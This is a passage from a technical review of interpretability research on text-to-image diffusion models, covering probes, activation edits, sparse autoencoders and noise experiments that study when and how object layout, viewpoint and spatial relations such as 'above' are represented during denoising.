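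The evidence on number is more mixed. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) describes a test that adds noise to a generated picture and compares how well the model removes it under prompts with two different numbers. At high noise levels, the model removed the noise better under the "twelve" prompt for 80% to 100% of the plain pictures of twelve objects. The denoiser can evidently relate the number word to a layout that is still mostly noise.

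*DifFRACT* (2026) examines learned features, components that a separate network extracts from the activations. One feature of the image tokens grew stronger as the number of objects increased, so the model represents quantity in the picture. The weakness in counting seems to be on the text side, where a prompt for five apples also activated features for neighbouring numbers. In prompts that asked for five objects, amplifying the features for larger numbers produced more objects. But amplifying "four" gave about five and a half objects on average, and amplifying "five" gave more than six.

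## Relations between two objects in the hidden activations

The probes for foreground and depth read one position at a time. A relation such as "the cup rests on the table" holds between two objects, so researchers have also trained probes on pairs of regions.

### Questions about pairs of regions

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested whether a classifier could answer seven yes-or-no questions about two regions of a photograph, A and B, from Stable Diffusion's activations. One question was whether B supports A, and another whether one region is the other's shadow. The question on occlusion was whether A and B are visible parts of a single object, separated by something in front of it. For each question, they took 400 training photographs from an existing labelled collection and followed these steps:

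1. Turn the photograph into a latent, add noise, and run the U-Net once with an empty prompt.
2. Enlarge one layer's activations to the size of the photograph, and average them over region A to get a vector v_A and over region B to get v_B.
3. Subtract one vector from the other.
4. Train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between the "yes" and "no" examples.
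5. Repeat for every layer and noise level, choose the best combination on separate photographs, and score it on a test set.

The order of the two regions matters for the questions about support and depth. If a table supports a cup, for example, the cup doesn't support the table. For these two questions, the classifier therefore receives v_A − v_B, which changes sign when the regions swap places. The other five questions have the same answer in either order, so the classifier receives |v_A − v_B|, the absolute value of each difference.

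The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair. Guessing gives 50%. VQGAN is an older image generator that doesn't use diffusion.

| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | CLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
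| Is one the other's shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Stable Diffusion did well on depth, shadows and support, and worst on material and occlusion. When Zhan and colleagues had it fill in a masked part of a photograph, it drew a new tail for a partly hidden cat instead of joining the visible tail to the body. Current models also do badly on occlusion in SpatialGenEval. For all seven questions, the best result came from the same layer, in the half of the U-Net that restores resolution, and at a fairly low noise level. The scores therefore describe a nearly clean picture and don't show when a relation forms during generation.

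The support score is weaker evidence of a relation than it looks. A linear classifier on a difference can be rewritten as

w · (v_A − v_B) + b = w · v_A − w · v_B + b

so it gives each region a score of its own and compares the two. For depth this is exactly right, because distance from the camera belongs to each region separately. For support, it means that the classifier may have learned that cups and papers usually rest on things and that tables usually hold them, without registering that this cup is on this table. Position could help too, since a support is usually below its object and a shadow usually touches what casts it. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a classifier that received only the positions and sizes of the regions. VQGAN's 84.1 on support and 89.0 on shadows suggest that much of the distance from 50% is easy to cover.

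*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes a probe whose score doesn't split up in this way. The probe passes two patches through two different learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results, so the score depends on both patches at once. On DINOv2, it was 90.2% accurate at classifying whether two patches belonged to the same object, while always answering "different" was 72.6% accurate. Nobody seems to have applied the same test to support or shadows in a diffusion model.

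Good scores on photographs also don't guarantee that generated pictures will show a relation correctly. Zhan and colleagues could read the relation between objects and their shadows from Stable Diffusion with a score of 95.4. Yet *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) trained a classifier to detect generated images using only the outlines of objects and their shadows, and it could exploit shadows that didn't fit their objects.

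### Two spheres that stay in place

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) removed the shortcut through position for one relation, the direction from which the camera views a pair of objects. A model needs information like this to put a lamp on a chair's own left when the chair faces away from the viewer.

Each of the 48 rendered scenes contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, with a light that casts shadows. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. The spheres' relative size in the image, the shading, the shadows and the perspective of the floor still change. The quantity to decode is α, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line joining the spheres.

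Ding passed these renders through eight models. For each sphere, the program averages the activations in a small square at its centre, which gives vectors a and b. It takes the difference a − b and subtracts the average difference over all views along the same camera path. This removes whatever stays constant as the camera moves, such as the spheres' colours. The shared-plane probe then tries to predict the remainder, h̃, from the angle:

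h̃(α) ≈ W u(α), where u(α) = (cos α, sin α)

W has two columns, w₁ and w₂, each as long as an activation vector, so the prediction is cos α · w₁ + sin α · w₂. It equals w₁ at 0°, w₂ at 90° and −w₁ at 180°. As α goes from 0° to 360°, the predicted activation moves around a loop in the plane containing w₁ and w₂. Representing the angle by its cosine and sine, rather than by a single number, also keeps 359° close to 1°.

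This reverses the usual direction of a probe. An ordinary probe can succeed even if α is only a weak signal among many others. The shared-plane probe gets a high R² only if α accounts for much of the change in the whole vector and does so in the same way in every scene, because all scenes share one W. Sharing W is important because, as Ding points out, anything that varies smoothly within a single scene as the camera circles will partly follow a cosine and a sine.

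### Beyond the probe's training range

Even with the spheres' positions fixed, a few simple measurements, such as how large each sphere looks and where its shadow falls, may be enough to work out α. To test this, Ding trained two kinds of decoder to estimate α from a single image. One is a linear probe on a model's activations for both spheres, which predicts the cosine and sine of α and so gives the angle. The other is a small neural network that receives only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

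The two are equally good at familiar camera positions, so Ding tested them at unfamiliar ones. The training cameras move along six circles. The test cameras move along four ellipses, in scenes that weren't used for training. A test view counts as inside the training range if its distance to the nearest training camera is less than a quarter of the distance between the spheres, and as outside if it is at least half. Guessing gives an average error of 90°.

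| Source of the estimate | Training | Shared plane, R² | Error inside range | Error outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | diffusion | 0.71 | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | diffusion | 0.87 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 0.68 | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion | 0.52 | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | pictures only | 0.69 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 0.53 | 2.1° | 6.2° |
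| CLIP | matching pictures to text | 0.54 | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | matching pictures to text | 0.41 | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Visible geometry | small neural network | not applicable | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Outside the range, the geometry decoder fails, while the probes on seven of the eight models err by only 6° to 8°. So the activations contain more than this short list of measurements, or contain them in a form that extends better to new positions. This result shows extrapolation only by the probes, since the models may have seen similar viewpoints in training. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but the worst extrapolation, so a strong plane in the activations doesn't guarantee that a probe will generalise.

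Four of the eight models don't generate images from noise, and three of them (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP) didn't learn to produce pictures at all. All four still have a shared plane and extrapolate as well as the diffusion models do. A diffusion model may therefore acquire this representation because it is useful for processing pictures in general. Ding shows only that the models share the form of the representation, and didn't check whether one model's plane corresponds to another's. The controls include a probe on each model's input but not an untrained network. The input probe is much less accurate, with an error of 31° inside the range for PixArt-α.

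The results depend on the objects being simple. Varying the lighting or colours between scenes raised PixArt-α's error outside the range to only 8° and 12°, but varying the floor raised it to 40° and replacing the spheres with cylinders raised it to 68°. Ding attributes the failure on cylinders to camera height, which changes how much of a cylinder's top is visible. Every view outside the range also combined its direction with an unfamiliar height, so the experiment can't separate the effects of direction and height.

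With scanned household objects, no model had a useful shared plane. The highest R² was 0.14, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For PixArt-α, a plane fitted within one scene explained about a quarter of the variance, but each pair of objects needed a separate plane. Outside the range, the probes on PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 were off by more than 90°, and the probe on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was off by 14°.

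### A plane that forms at block 6

The plane appears suddenly in PixArt-α's denoiser, which has 28 blocks numbered from 0. The plane's R² rises from 0.30 at the input to 0.42 after block 5, then jumps to 0.71 after block 6 and falls to 0.52 after block 7. The peak stays at block 6 when the prompt is empty. It also appears at block 6 in DiT-XL/2, which has a similar design but receives no text, so the plane doesn't depend on a description of the scene.

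Ding calls the plane relational because it explains 71% of the variance in the difference between the spheres' activations, while a plane fitted to either sphere alone explains 5%. The 5% is hard to reconcile with the 47% that the plane explained when the two spheres' activations were placed side by side. That fit handles each entry of the vector separately, so its score should be a weighted average of the scores for the two spheres, and two scores of 5% can't average 47%. The 5% may come from fitting one common plane to both spheres, since changes in their activations would partly cancel if they went in opposite directions. In that case, each sphere's activations would contain the viewing direction, and subtracting them would mainly remove changes the spheres share.

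The attention weights also make it doubtful that the model compares the spheres at block 6. There, the tokens of the two spheres attend to each other about as much as they would if attention were spread evenly, and this attention peaks only in blocks 9 to 21. The plane may reflect only how each sphere looks from a given side, and the comparison may come from the researcher's subtraction.

### Editing the plane

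To find out whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding edited the activations at block 6 and decoded α from later blocks. One edit erased the direction by setting the spheres' coordinates in the plane to their average values. Another tried to reverse it by adding

W[u(α + 180°) − u(α)]

to the activations, with the half of W for each sphere applied to that sphere's tokens. For comparison, Ding also erased six other directions that together contained at least as much variance as the plane, and made an equally large shift in a random plane.

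| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Erase the plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Erase six other directions | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Reverse the direction in the plane | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Same shift in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

Erasing the plane damaged the information about spatial direction much more than erasing the six other directions in the activations did, even though erasing those six changed the model's output almost four times as much. Later blocks therefore get some of their information about spatial direction through the plane, but they recovered most of the erased information. After the spatial direction was reversed, the decoded angle at block 7 was about 90° from both the old direction and the new one, and by the last block it had moved most of the way back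 to the old one.

Ding then tried to turn the viewpoint of generated pictures. Ding first ran the denoising process backwards from each render to find a noisy latent that would reproduce it, which worked well for 8 of 16 renders. Ding then generated each picture again, holding the plane's coordinates at a new direction in blocks 2 to 12 at every step to request a turn of 90° or 180°. Compared with the most similar render of the same scene, the view had turned by only 2° or less on average and 7° at most. The edit instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

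A different method adjusted the latent image, using a probe at block 6 as a guide. At each step, the program computed how to change the latent to reduce

L = 1 − cos(α̂ − α*)

where α̂ is the decoded direction and α* is the target, 90° away from the original. At high strength, the decoded direction came within 10° of the target, but the picture kept its viewpoint. The spheres changed colour, and stronger guidance spoiled the floor and lighting. The spheres cover 5% of the latent but received 42% of the adjustment, because the probe reads only their tokens. Repainting the spheres was evidently an easier way to change the probe's answer than redrawing the scene from another side.

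### Why the viewpoint did not turn

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish three claims about how a model represents a property. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from inputs like those in its training set. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the inputs that determine the property. It is steerable if editing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model behave as if the property had changed. They could decode how far a robot had progressed in its task, but shifting the activations toward more progress didn't make the robot act as if it were further along. Similarly, Ding's probe for simple spheres generalises to new camera positions, but editing the activations doesn't turn the camera.

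Ding concludes that the plane does not control the scene. On this reading, the floor, shadows and background together determine the viewpoint, and the activations on the spheres encode how the spheres should look from it. This would explain why changing those activations affected the spheres' material.

The edits may also have missed other copies of the same information. Ding edited only the tokens in the middle of each sphere, so the floor and shadows could still indicate the old direction, and self-attention would let that information return to the spheres' tokens in later blocks. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that when a network represents one concept with several features, the best vector for predicting its behaviour may be especially likely to differ from the best one for controlling it, which the paper calls a "predict/control discrepancy".

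The recovery after block 6 fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it. Language models show similar recoveries. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed grammatical information from one layer and found that later layers could restore much of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is disabled, another compensates by having a larger effect.

The generation method also made the task harder, because Ding started from a latent chosen to reproduce the original picture, so the starting noise already contained the old viewpoint. Chen and colleagues did move objects by editing activations, but they changed the whole grid in many layers. A fairer test for viewing direction would find the plane's counterparts on the floor and in the shadows, edit them together with the spheres, and start from fresh noise. If the view still didn't turn, Ding's conclusion would be much stronger.

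The choice of direction could matter too. In language models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that reads a concept best differs from the one that steers it best. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between average activations. This may be a problem for Ding's guidance experiment, which relied on a decoder. It is less likely to explain why the other experiment failed, because W predicts average activations for each angle.

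Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, identify another obstacle in FLUX. When they prompted it for five stages of a change, such as hair going from straight to coily, the activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between the two ends. Steering along a fitted curve produced smoother changes than steering along the line. Ding's plane allows for a loop, but an edit within the plane would leave any part of the viewing direction encoded outside it at its old value, which might conflict with the new one.

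Other properties can be steered with a model that interprets the activations. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its answers about layout and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6 of 28, which suggests that this information is available early. They then trained small additions to the denoiser's weights so that the language model would give a desired answer, such as "pencil" for the medium. With a strict limit on how much the picture could change, this produced the requested style, lighting or weather in 41% of cases, compared with 16% when a vision-language model read the partly finished picture instead. Unlike Ding's probe, the language model uses activations from the whole image, but Yamamoto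 and colleagues didn't try to steer the viewpoint.

Editing the text representation can also change spatial relations. Wang and colleagues moved objects in their small model's images by replacing the vector for one relation with the vector for another inside a text token. *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens* (2026) describes a way to control viewpoint by turning the camera's position and angle into an extra token, which the model processes along with the prompt.

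Work on video models suggests that the blocks where a property can be read most accurately may be poor places to change it. In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes recovered the camera's position and angle most accurately from blocks 13 to 21 of a 32-block video transformer. They reasoned that by then the model was already using this information to generate other parts of the picture, so they trained new camera inputs that entered only the first eight blocks. This improved visual quality by about 10% compared with adding the inputs throughout the network.

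*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for physical plausibility in the video model Wan. Probes worked best at block 22 of 30, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 did the most harm. Some of that difference is expected, because noise added early passes through every later block. Block 6 of PixArt-α may likewise be a convenient place to read the viewing direction after earlier computations have determined it.

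## Sparse features and how early the layout is settled

A probe can find only the property that researchers trained it to find. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers split the activations into components, then try to work out what each one represents. They have used this method to track how images develop over the denoising steps. Experiments with prompts and starting noise add evidence about when the positions of objects are set.

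### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations. The method assumes that a network can represent many more concepts than its activations have entries, because only a few concepts are active at a time. In the common top-k design, the autoencoder computes

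z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation, and z contains one score for each feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, so the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible.

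Suppose an activation has three entries, (3, 0.2, 2), and the dictionary has four features: "dog" (1, 0, 0), "grass" (0, 1, 0), "fur" (0, 0, 1) and "sky" (0, 0.8, −0.6). If b is zero and the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 3, 0.2, 2 and −1.04. With k = 2, only "dog" and "fur" are kept, and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2), which omits the small amount of "grass".

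The features are unlabeled. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few features, so a feature may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes a study by Surkov and colleagues as the first to apply sparse autoencoders to a Stable Diffusion model. They examined four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo and found features that people could interpret and use to change the image. But they studied the model as a one-step generator, so their results don't show how features develop over the course of generation.

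### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 denoising steps. They collected activations for 200,000 prompts at the first, middle and last steps. The activations came from three cross-attention blocks, one at the narrowest point of the U-Net, where the grid is 8 by 8, and one on either side, where the grid is 16 by 16.

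At each position, they recorded the block's output minus its input, a vector of 1,280 numbers. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and moment, with 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at once. They then labelled the features automatically:

1. Generate pictures for 40,000 new prompts and record where each feature is active.
2. Use other vision models to name and outline the objects in the finished pictures.
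3. Give a feature an object's name if the feature's active area and the object's outline have an IoU above 0.5.

A feature can have several names, such as "field", "lawn" and "golf course". Tinaz and colleagues averaged the names' Word2Vec vectors to get one vector per feature. Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that are used in similar ways. To predict where a church would appear, they found the most active features at each position, compared those features' vectors with the vector for "church", and marked the positions where they were similar enough.

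They tested this on the nouns in another 5,000 prompts. At the first step, features from the narrowest block predicted the objects' final outlines with a mean IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy rose until the middle of generation and then levelled off. By the last step, the predicted outline of one church left out its doors and windows, probably because those parts had their own, more specific features.

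An IoU of 0.26 is low. In Tang and colleagues' test of heat maps, marking the whole picture as the object scored 0.20, although that test used different pictures. An 8 by 8 grid also can't produce a precise outline. The first-step features therefore give a rough idea of where objects will be, and the paper's examples are more convincing than its average score.

Tinaz and colleagues also looked at the model's estimate of the finished picture, which Chen and colleagues had not done in their work on early foreground masks. At the first step, this estimate contained no visible trace of the objects. This absence makes it more likely that the activations contain a layout before the output does. But a trained predictor might find traces in the estimate that people can't see, as Ghorbani's results for human movement suggest.

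At the first step, the denoiser receives only the prompt, the step number and random noise. Any layout in its activations must come from those inputs and from what the model learned in training.

### Editing layout and style at different stages

To test whether the features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of it. They changed the output of the narrowest block as follows:

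inside the chosen quarter: Δ + β Σ f

elsewhere: Δ − Σ f

Δ is the block's original update, the sum runs over the directions f of all the features labelled with the object's name, and β sets the strength. They also scaled the strength at each position by the size of the feature scores there. They tested ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and used a segmentation network to check which quarter contained each object's centre.

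For style edits, they added a single feature, such as one most active in cartoons, at every position. They counted an edit as successful if it made the picture any more similar to the feature's labels, according to CLIP. The early stage covered the first 40% of generation, the middle stage the next 40%, and the final stage the last 20%. In the table, LPIPS measures how different the edited picture looks from the original.

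| Stage | Object in chosen quarter (%) | Successful style edits (%) | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Guessing would put the object in the correct quarter of the image 25% of the time. Edits could move objects in the early stage but mostly not later. In one picture, a middle-stage edit meant to move a book turned a teacup into a second book. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and final-stage ones changed only small details of texture.

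The comparison of layout edits isn't entirely fair, because the edit strength β was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. Tinaz and colleagues needed a large value early on, perhaps because the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the edited block. Some of the failure in the middle stage could come from the weaker edit, although it was already strong enough to distort the pictures. Testing the same range of strengths at every stage would settle this. Tinaz and colleagues did vary the strength for the cartoon feature, and no value they tried produced a consistent cartoon style in the early stage.

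### Changing the prompt partway through

Researchers can also study timing without editing activations. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) began generating an image from a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", then switched at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". They used a vision-language model to check whether the person looked old. They repeated this for every step with 100 seeds to find how late the new prompt could still add the concept. They excluded seeds that produced the concept without the switch.

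One study switched prompts during denoising to add a concept to the image, testing about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early. Age and gender could be added somewhat later, and accessories later still. Adding accessories still worked half the time with 46% of the denoising schedule left in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 41% in SDXL and 53% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

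Unusual combinations required an earlier switch, so a horse in a living room had to be added to the prompt sooner than a cat did. Removing a concept also tended to stop working much earlier than adding one. Once the picture had begun to form with the concept in the prompt, deleting the word often left the concept in the image.

Concepts became fixed earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev than in the other models. Sammani and colleagues connect this with rectified flow, the training method these two models use. However, the models also follow different noise schedules, so their images may contain different amounts of noise at the same fraction of the schedule.

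The finding that style must be set early seems to conflict with Tinaz and colleagues' success in changing it during the middle stage. This may be partly because a new prompt stays in effect until the end, while their edits lasted for only one stage. The prompt may need to specify a style early even if most of its visible effects develop later. Adding a feature directly may also have a stronger effect than changing a word. In SDXL, switching the style of a bowl of fruit had no effect from about halfway onwards, but Tinaz and colleagues' middle stage continued until 80% of the way through.

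These prompt switches tested whether a concept appeared, not where, so they provide only indirect evidence about layout, through how much of the original picture survived. The CLIP similarity between the original and edited pictures was 0.93 when Sammani and colleagues switched late enough that only 30% of insertions succeeded, and 0.77 when they switched early enough for 90% to succeed. A direct test would switch the prompt from "a square above a circle" to "a square below a circle" at each step and find when the objects stopped changing places.

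Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, used prompt switches to check whether sparse features can reveal when a change entered the picture. They recorded activations at six moments in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A linear prediction from each moment to the next explained about two-thirds of the variance, so an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence would spend much of its dictionary on information carried over from earlier. They therefore subtracted the prediction:

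r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the activation at moment i, W_i and b_i are the predictor's fitted parameters, and r_i is the remainder. They trained one autoencoder on the first activation and all the remainders together. Most of its features were concentrated at a single change between moments.

Yeung and colleagues then switched between prompts, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known times. The five features that changed most identified the right time in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The method could help date changes in layout, but the researchers acknowledge that these features don't identify what kind of change occurred. The study also didn't establish what the features mean or whether the features cause the change.

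### Early signs of a failed picture

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how soon attention maps can predict the quality of a finished picture. They trained a small convolutional network to predict the finished picture's ImageReward score from the words' attention maps at one early step. This score is an automatic estimate of how much people would like the picture and how well it fits the prompt.

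In their examples, scattered maps often preceded missing or badly drawn objects. For a prompt about a child surrounded by building blocks, the map for the blocks was scattered at step 5 of 25, and the blocks never appeared.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on 5,000 test prompts. A value of 1 would mean the network ranked all the pictures correctly.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
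|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Most of the useful information was therefore available a fifth of the way through. But these correlations compare pictures from different prompts, so the network may partly be detecting difficult prompts, which tend to score badly with any seed.

Choosing among seeds for the same prompt avoids this problem. When Cui and colleagues used the network to pick one of ten seeds, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. The early maps evidently helped less to choose a good FLUX seed than the correlation of 0.76 suggests. The scores also measure overall quality, so they don't show whether the network can predict where objects will go.

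### How the starting noise affects position

Some of the layout comes from the noise itself. In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated images from each of 20,000 noise samples using the same 25 prompts, five for each of five kinds of object. For nearly 10% of the samples, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place with all five sports-ball prompts. Ban and colleagues call a part of the noise that attracts objects a trigger patch.

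To test whether the patches cause objects to appear at their location, the researchers copied some of the strongest patches into other noise samples. An object appeared at the new position 44.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% when they filled the same area with fresh random noise of the same mean and variance.

Trigger patches are statistically unusual. Ban and colleagues made artificial ones by raising the standard deviation of the noise within a patch, which is normally 1. At 1.5, the patch attracted an object 90% of the time. An object's position can therefore depend on a chance irregularity in the noise that is unrelated to the prompt.

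They also trained a detector to predict objects' positions from the noise alone. Its average precision was 0.325, compared with 0.201 for one trained on shuffled labels. When the detector also had to predict the kind of object, its score fell to 0.091. This suggests that the noise influences where an object appears, while the prompt determines what it is.

The prompt and the noise can conflict. Ban and colleagues asked for an object "on the right side" using three samples of noise. With a strong trigger patch on the right, the object appeared on the right in 63.5% of pictures and on the left in 6.3%. With the patch on the left, it appeared on the right in 35.0% and on the left in 32.5%. The remaining pictures had objects on both sides or were hard to classify. One sample of each kind is too few for a general estimate, but in a larger test of ten prompts that mentioned left or right, choosing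 noise with a suitable trigger patch raised correct placement from 57.1% to 83.6%.

*Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024) reports that shifting all the starting noise sideways in Stable Diffusion 1.5 moved the objects, and the attention maps for the words moved with them. A word's attention map may therefore match its object simply because both depend on the noise. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* also found that the same noise put objects in nearly the same places under different prompts, and that training strengthened this dependence on the noise.

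These experiments mostly concern one object, or several of the same kind. For a relation such as "above", the noise may contain two suitable places for objects, with the prompt determining which object goes in each. If the noise makes one place much more likely than any other, the model would have to put one object in a less likely place to keep the two apart. This could contribute to the overlapping objects in *Draw and Tell*, but testing it would require comparing trigger patches in successful and failed pictures of two objects.

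### When objects can no longer move

A layout can be predictable before it is fixed. The starting noise already makes some positions more likely, and activations at the first step give a rough prediction, but researchers can still move objects after that. Chen and colleagues moved them during the first third of generation, and Tinaz and colleagues during the first 40%, though the latter mostly failed in the next 40%. The layout readings that Yamamoto and colleagues took improved relatively little after about the first fifth of generation.

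Together, these results suggest that the positions of the main objects usually become hard to change between a fifth and a half of the way through denoising. The exact point depends on the model, the noise schedule and the strength of the edit. The experiments that moved objects used U-Nets, so the estimate is less certain for diffusion transformers.

The general order seems to hold in the transformer DiT-XL/2 too. Zhao, Albrychiewicz and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, linked two simultaneous generations in this model and measured when each settled on its final form. Large-scale structure consistently settled before fine detail.

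Training experiments also suggest that the layout is settled in the noisy early steps. Most text-to-image models ignore coordinates written in a prompt. *Unlocking Spatial Grounding in Flow-Matching Models via SNR Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned to follow such coordinates when training concentrated on high noise levels, where the layout isn't yet visible. At lower noise levels, a model can see the layout and remove the remaining noise without using the coordinates, so it has less to learn from them.

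### Why object labels would miss "above"

Tinaz and colleagues' labels can identify a feature for "dog" and show where it is active, but they couldn't identify a feature for "above", even if the autoencoder had found one. A feature that was active on whichever object was higher might match a lamp in one picture and a bird in another. Its label would then be a list of unrelated names, or empty if no object matched often enough. A feature that was active on both objects, or in the space between them, might not match either outline.

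A feature for the upper half of the picture would be just as hard to recognise. Tinaz and colleagues did find features that were active only in particular corners or along particular edges, whatever the picture showed. They suspect these are by-products of training that help reduce the reconstruction error. To test whether any of these features help place objects, researchers could check whether they respond to words such as "above" and then edit them.

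The autoencoders may also have left out relations. With 20 active features, they explained only 45% to 65% of the variance in the prompted activations, and relations could be in the unexplained part. Relations may also be rare in the training data. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites earlier work that partly attributes models' poor placement of objects to training captions that seldom describe positions. If the prompts used to train an autoencoder also seldom describe positions, a feature for "above" would do little to reduce the autoencoder's error.

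No published study appears to have isolated a sparse feature for "above" or "left of" in an image model. Wang and colleagues traced such relations to attention heads instead. The number features in *DifFRACT* show that learned features can represent more than individual objects, so a relation feature remains possible.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also raise more general doubts about what sparse features represent. In *CASL*, they argue that the usual way of interpreting a feature, looking at the pictures that activate it most, works poorly for images because visual properties occur together. A smile, for example, changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so it is unclear which feature represents smiling. They also describe a study in which Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare how specific features are across layers and denoising steps. Kim and colleagues found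 that features tended to have a single meaning but didn't test whether they could control a picture.

CASL trains a sparse autoencoder, then adds supervision by using 1,000 real images per concept to learn which features change that concept. Each edit's score was the change in the intended attribute divided by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, CASL scored 4.5 and the next best method 3.4, though both scores varied widely between pictures. For youth, the scores were 1.8 and 1.7. These tests covered attributes of single subjects, in models that generate particular kinds of picture, such as faces. The same approach could target a relation if the training signal reliably distinguished "above" from "below".

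In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without learning a useful dictionary of features. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion transformers that generate pictures in one step. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Of the features they sampled from it, 0.5% were active in at least 64 pictures, the minimum they required for interpreting a feature.

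Single features could still be effective for editing. For changes such as making a table wooden, the best dictionaries achieved up to 86% of the improvement from using the full difference between two sets of activations. This figure uses the best edit strength for each picture, chosen after seeing the results. The benchmark covered colours, materials, textures and other local properties, but no relations between objects. D-Scope also interprets each feature from small patches, at most one per picture, which would usually be too small to show how two objects are arranged.

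D-Scope's method of selecting features suggests a way to look for relations. To find a feature for red, D-Scope subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress", which removes most of what the two descriptions share. Researchers could similarly compare activations from "a square above a circle" and "a circle above a square", using the same noise and many different pairs of objects. A feature that tracked the relation across all the pairs would be a candidate for "above". They could then edit that feature early in generation to test whether the objects change places.

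## How a small transformer turns "above" and "left" into positions

Large models contain too many attention heads for researchers to trace a word like "above" through all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on a task that involves little more than placing two objects. Their clearest results come from models that received a random vector for each word. Models that received vectors from the text encoder T5 instead took the relation mostly from the vectors for the shape words.

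### Two shapes on a grey canvas

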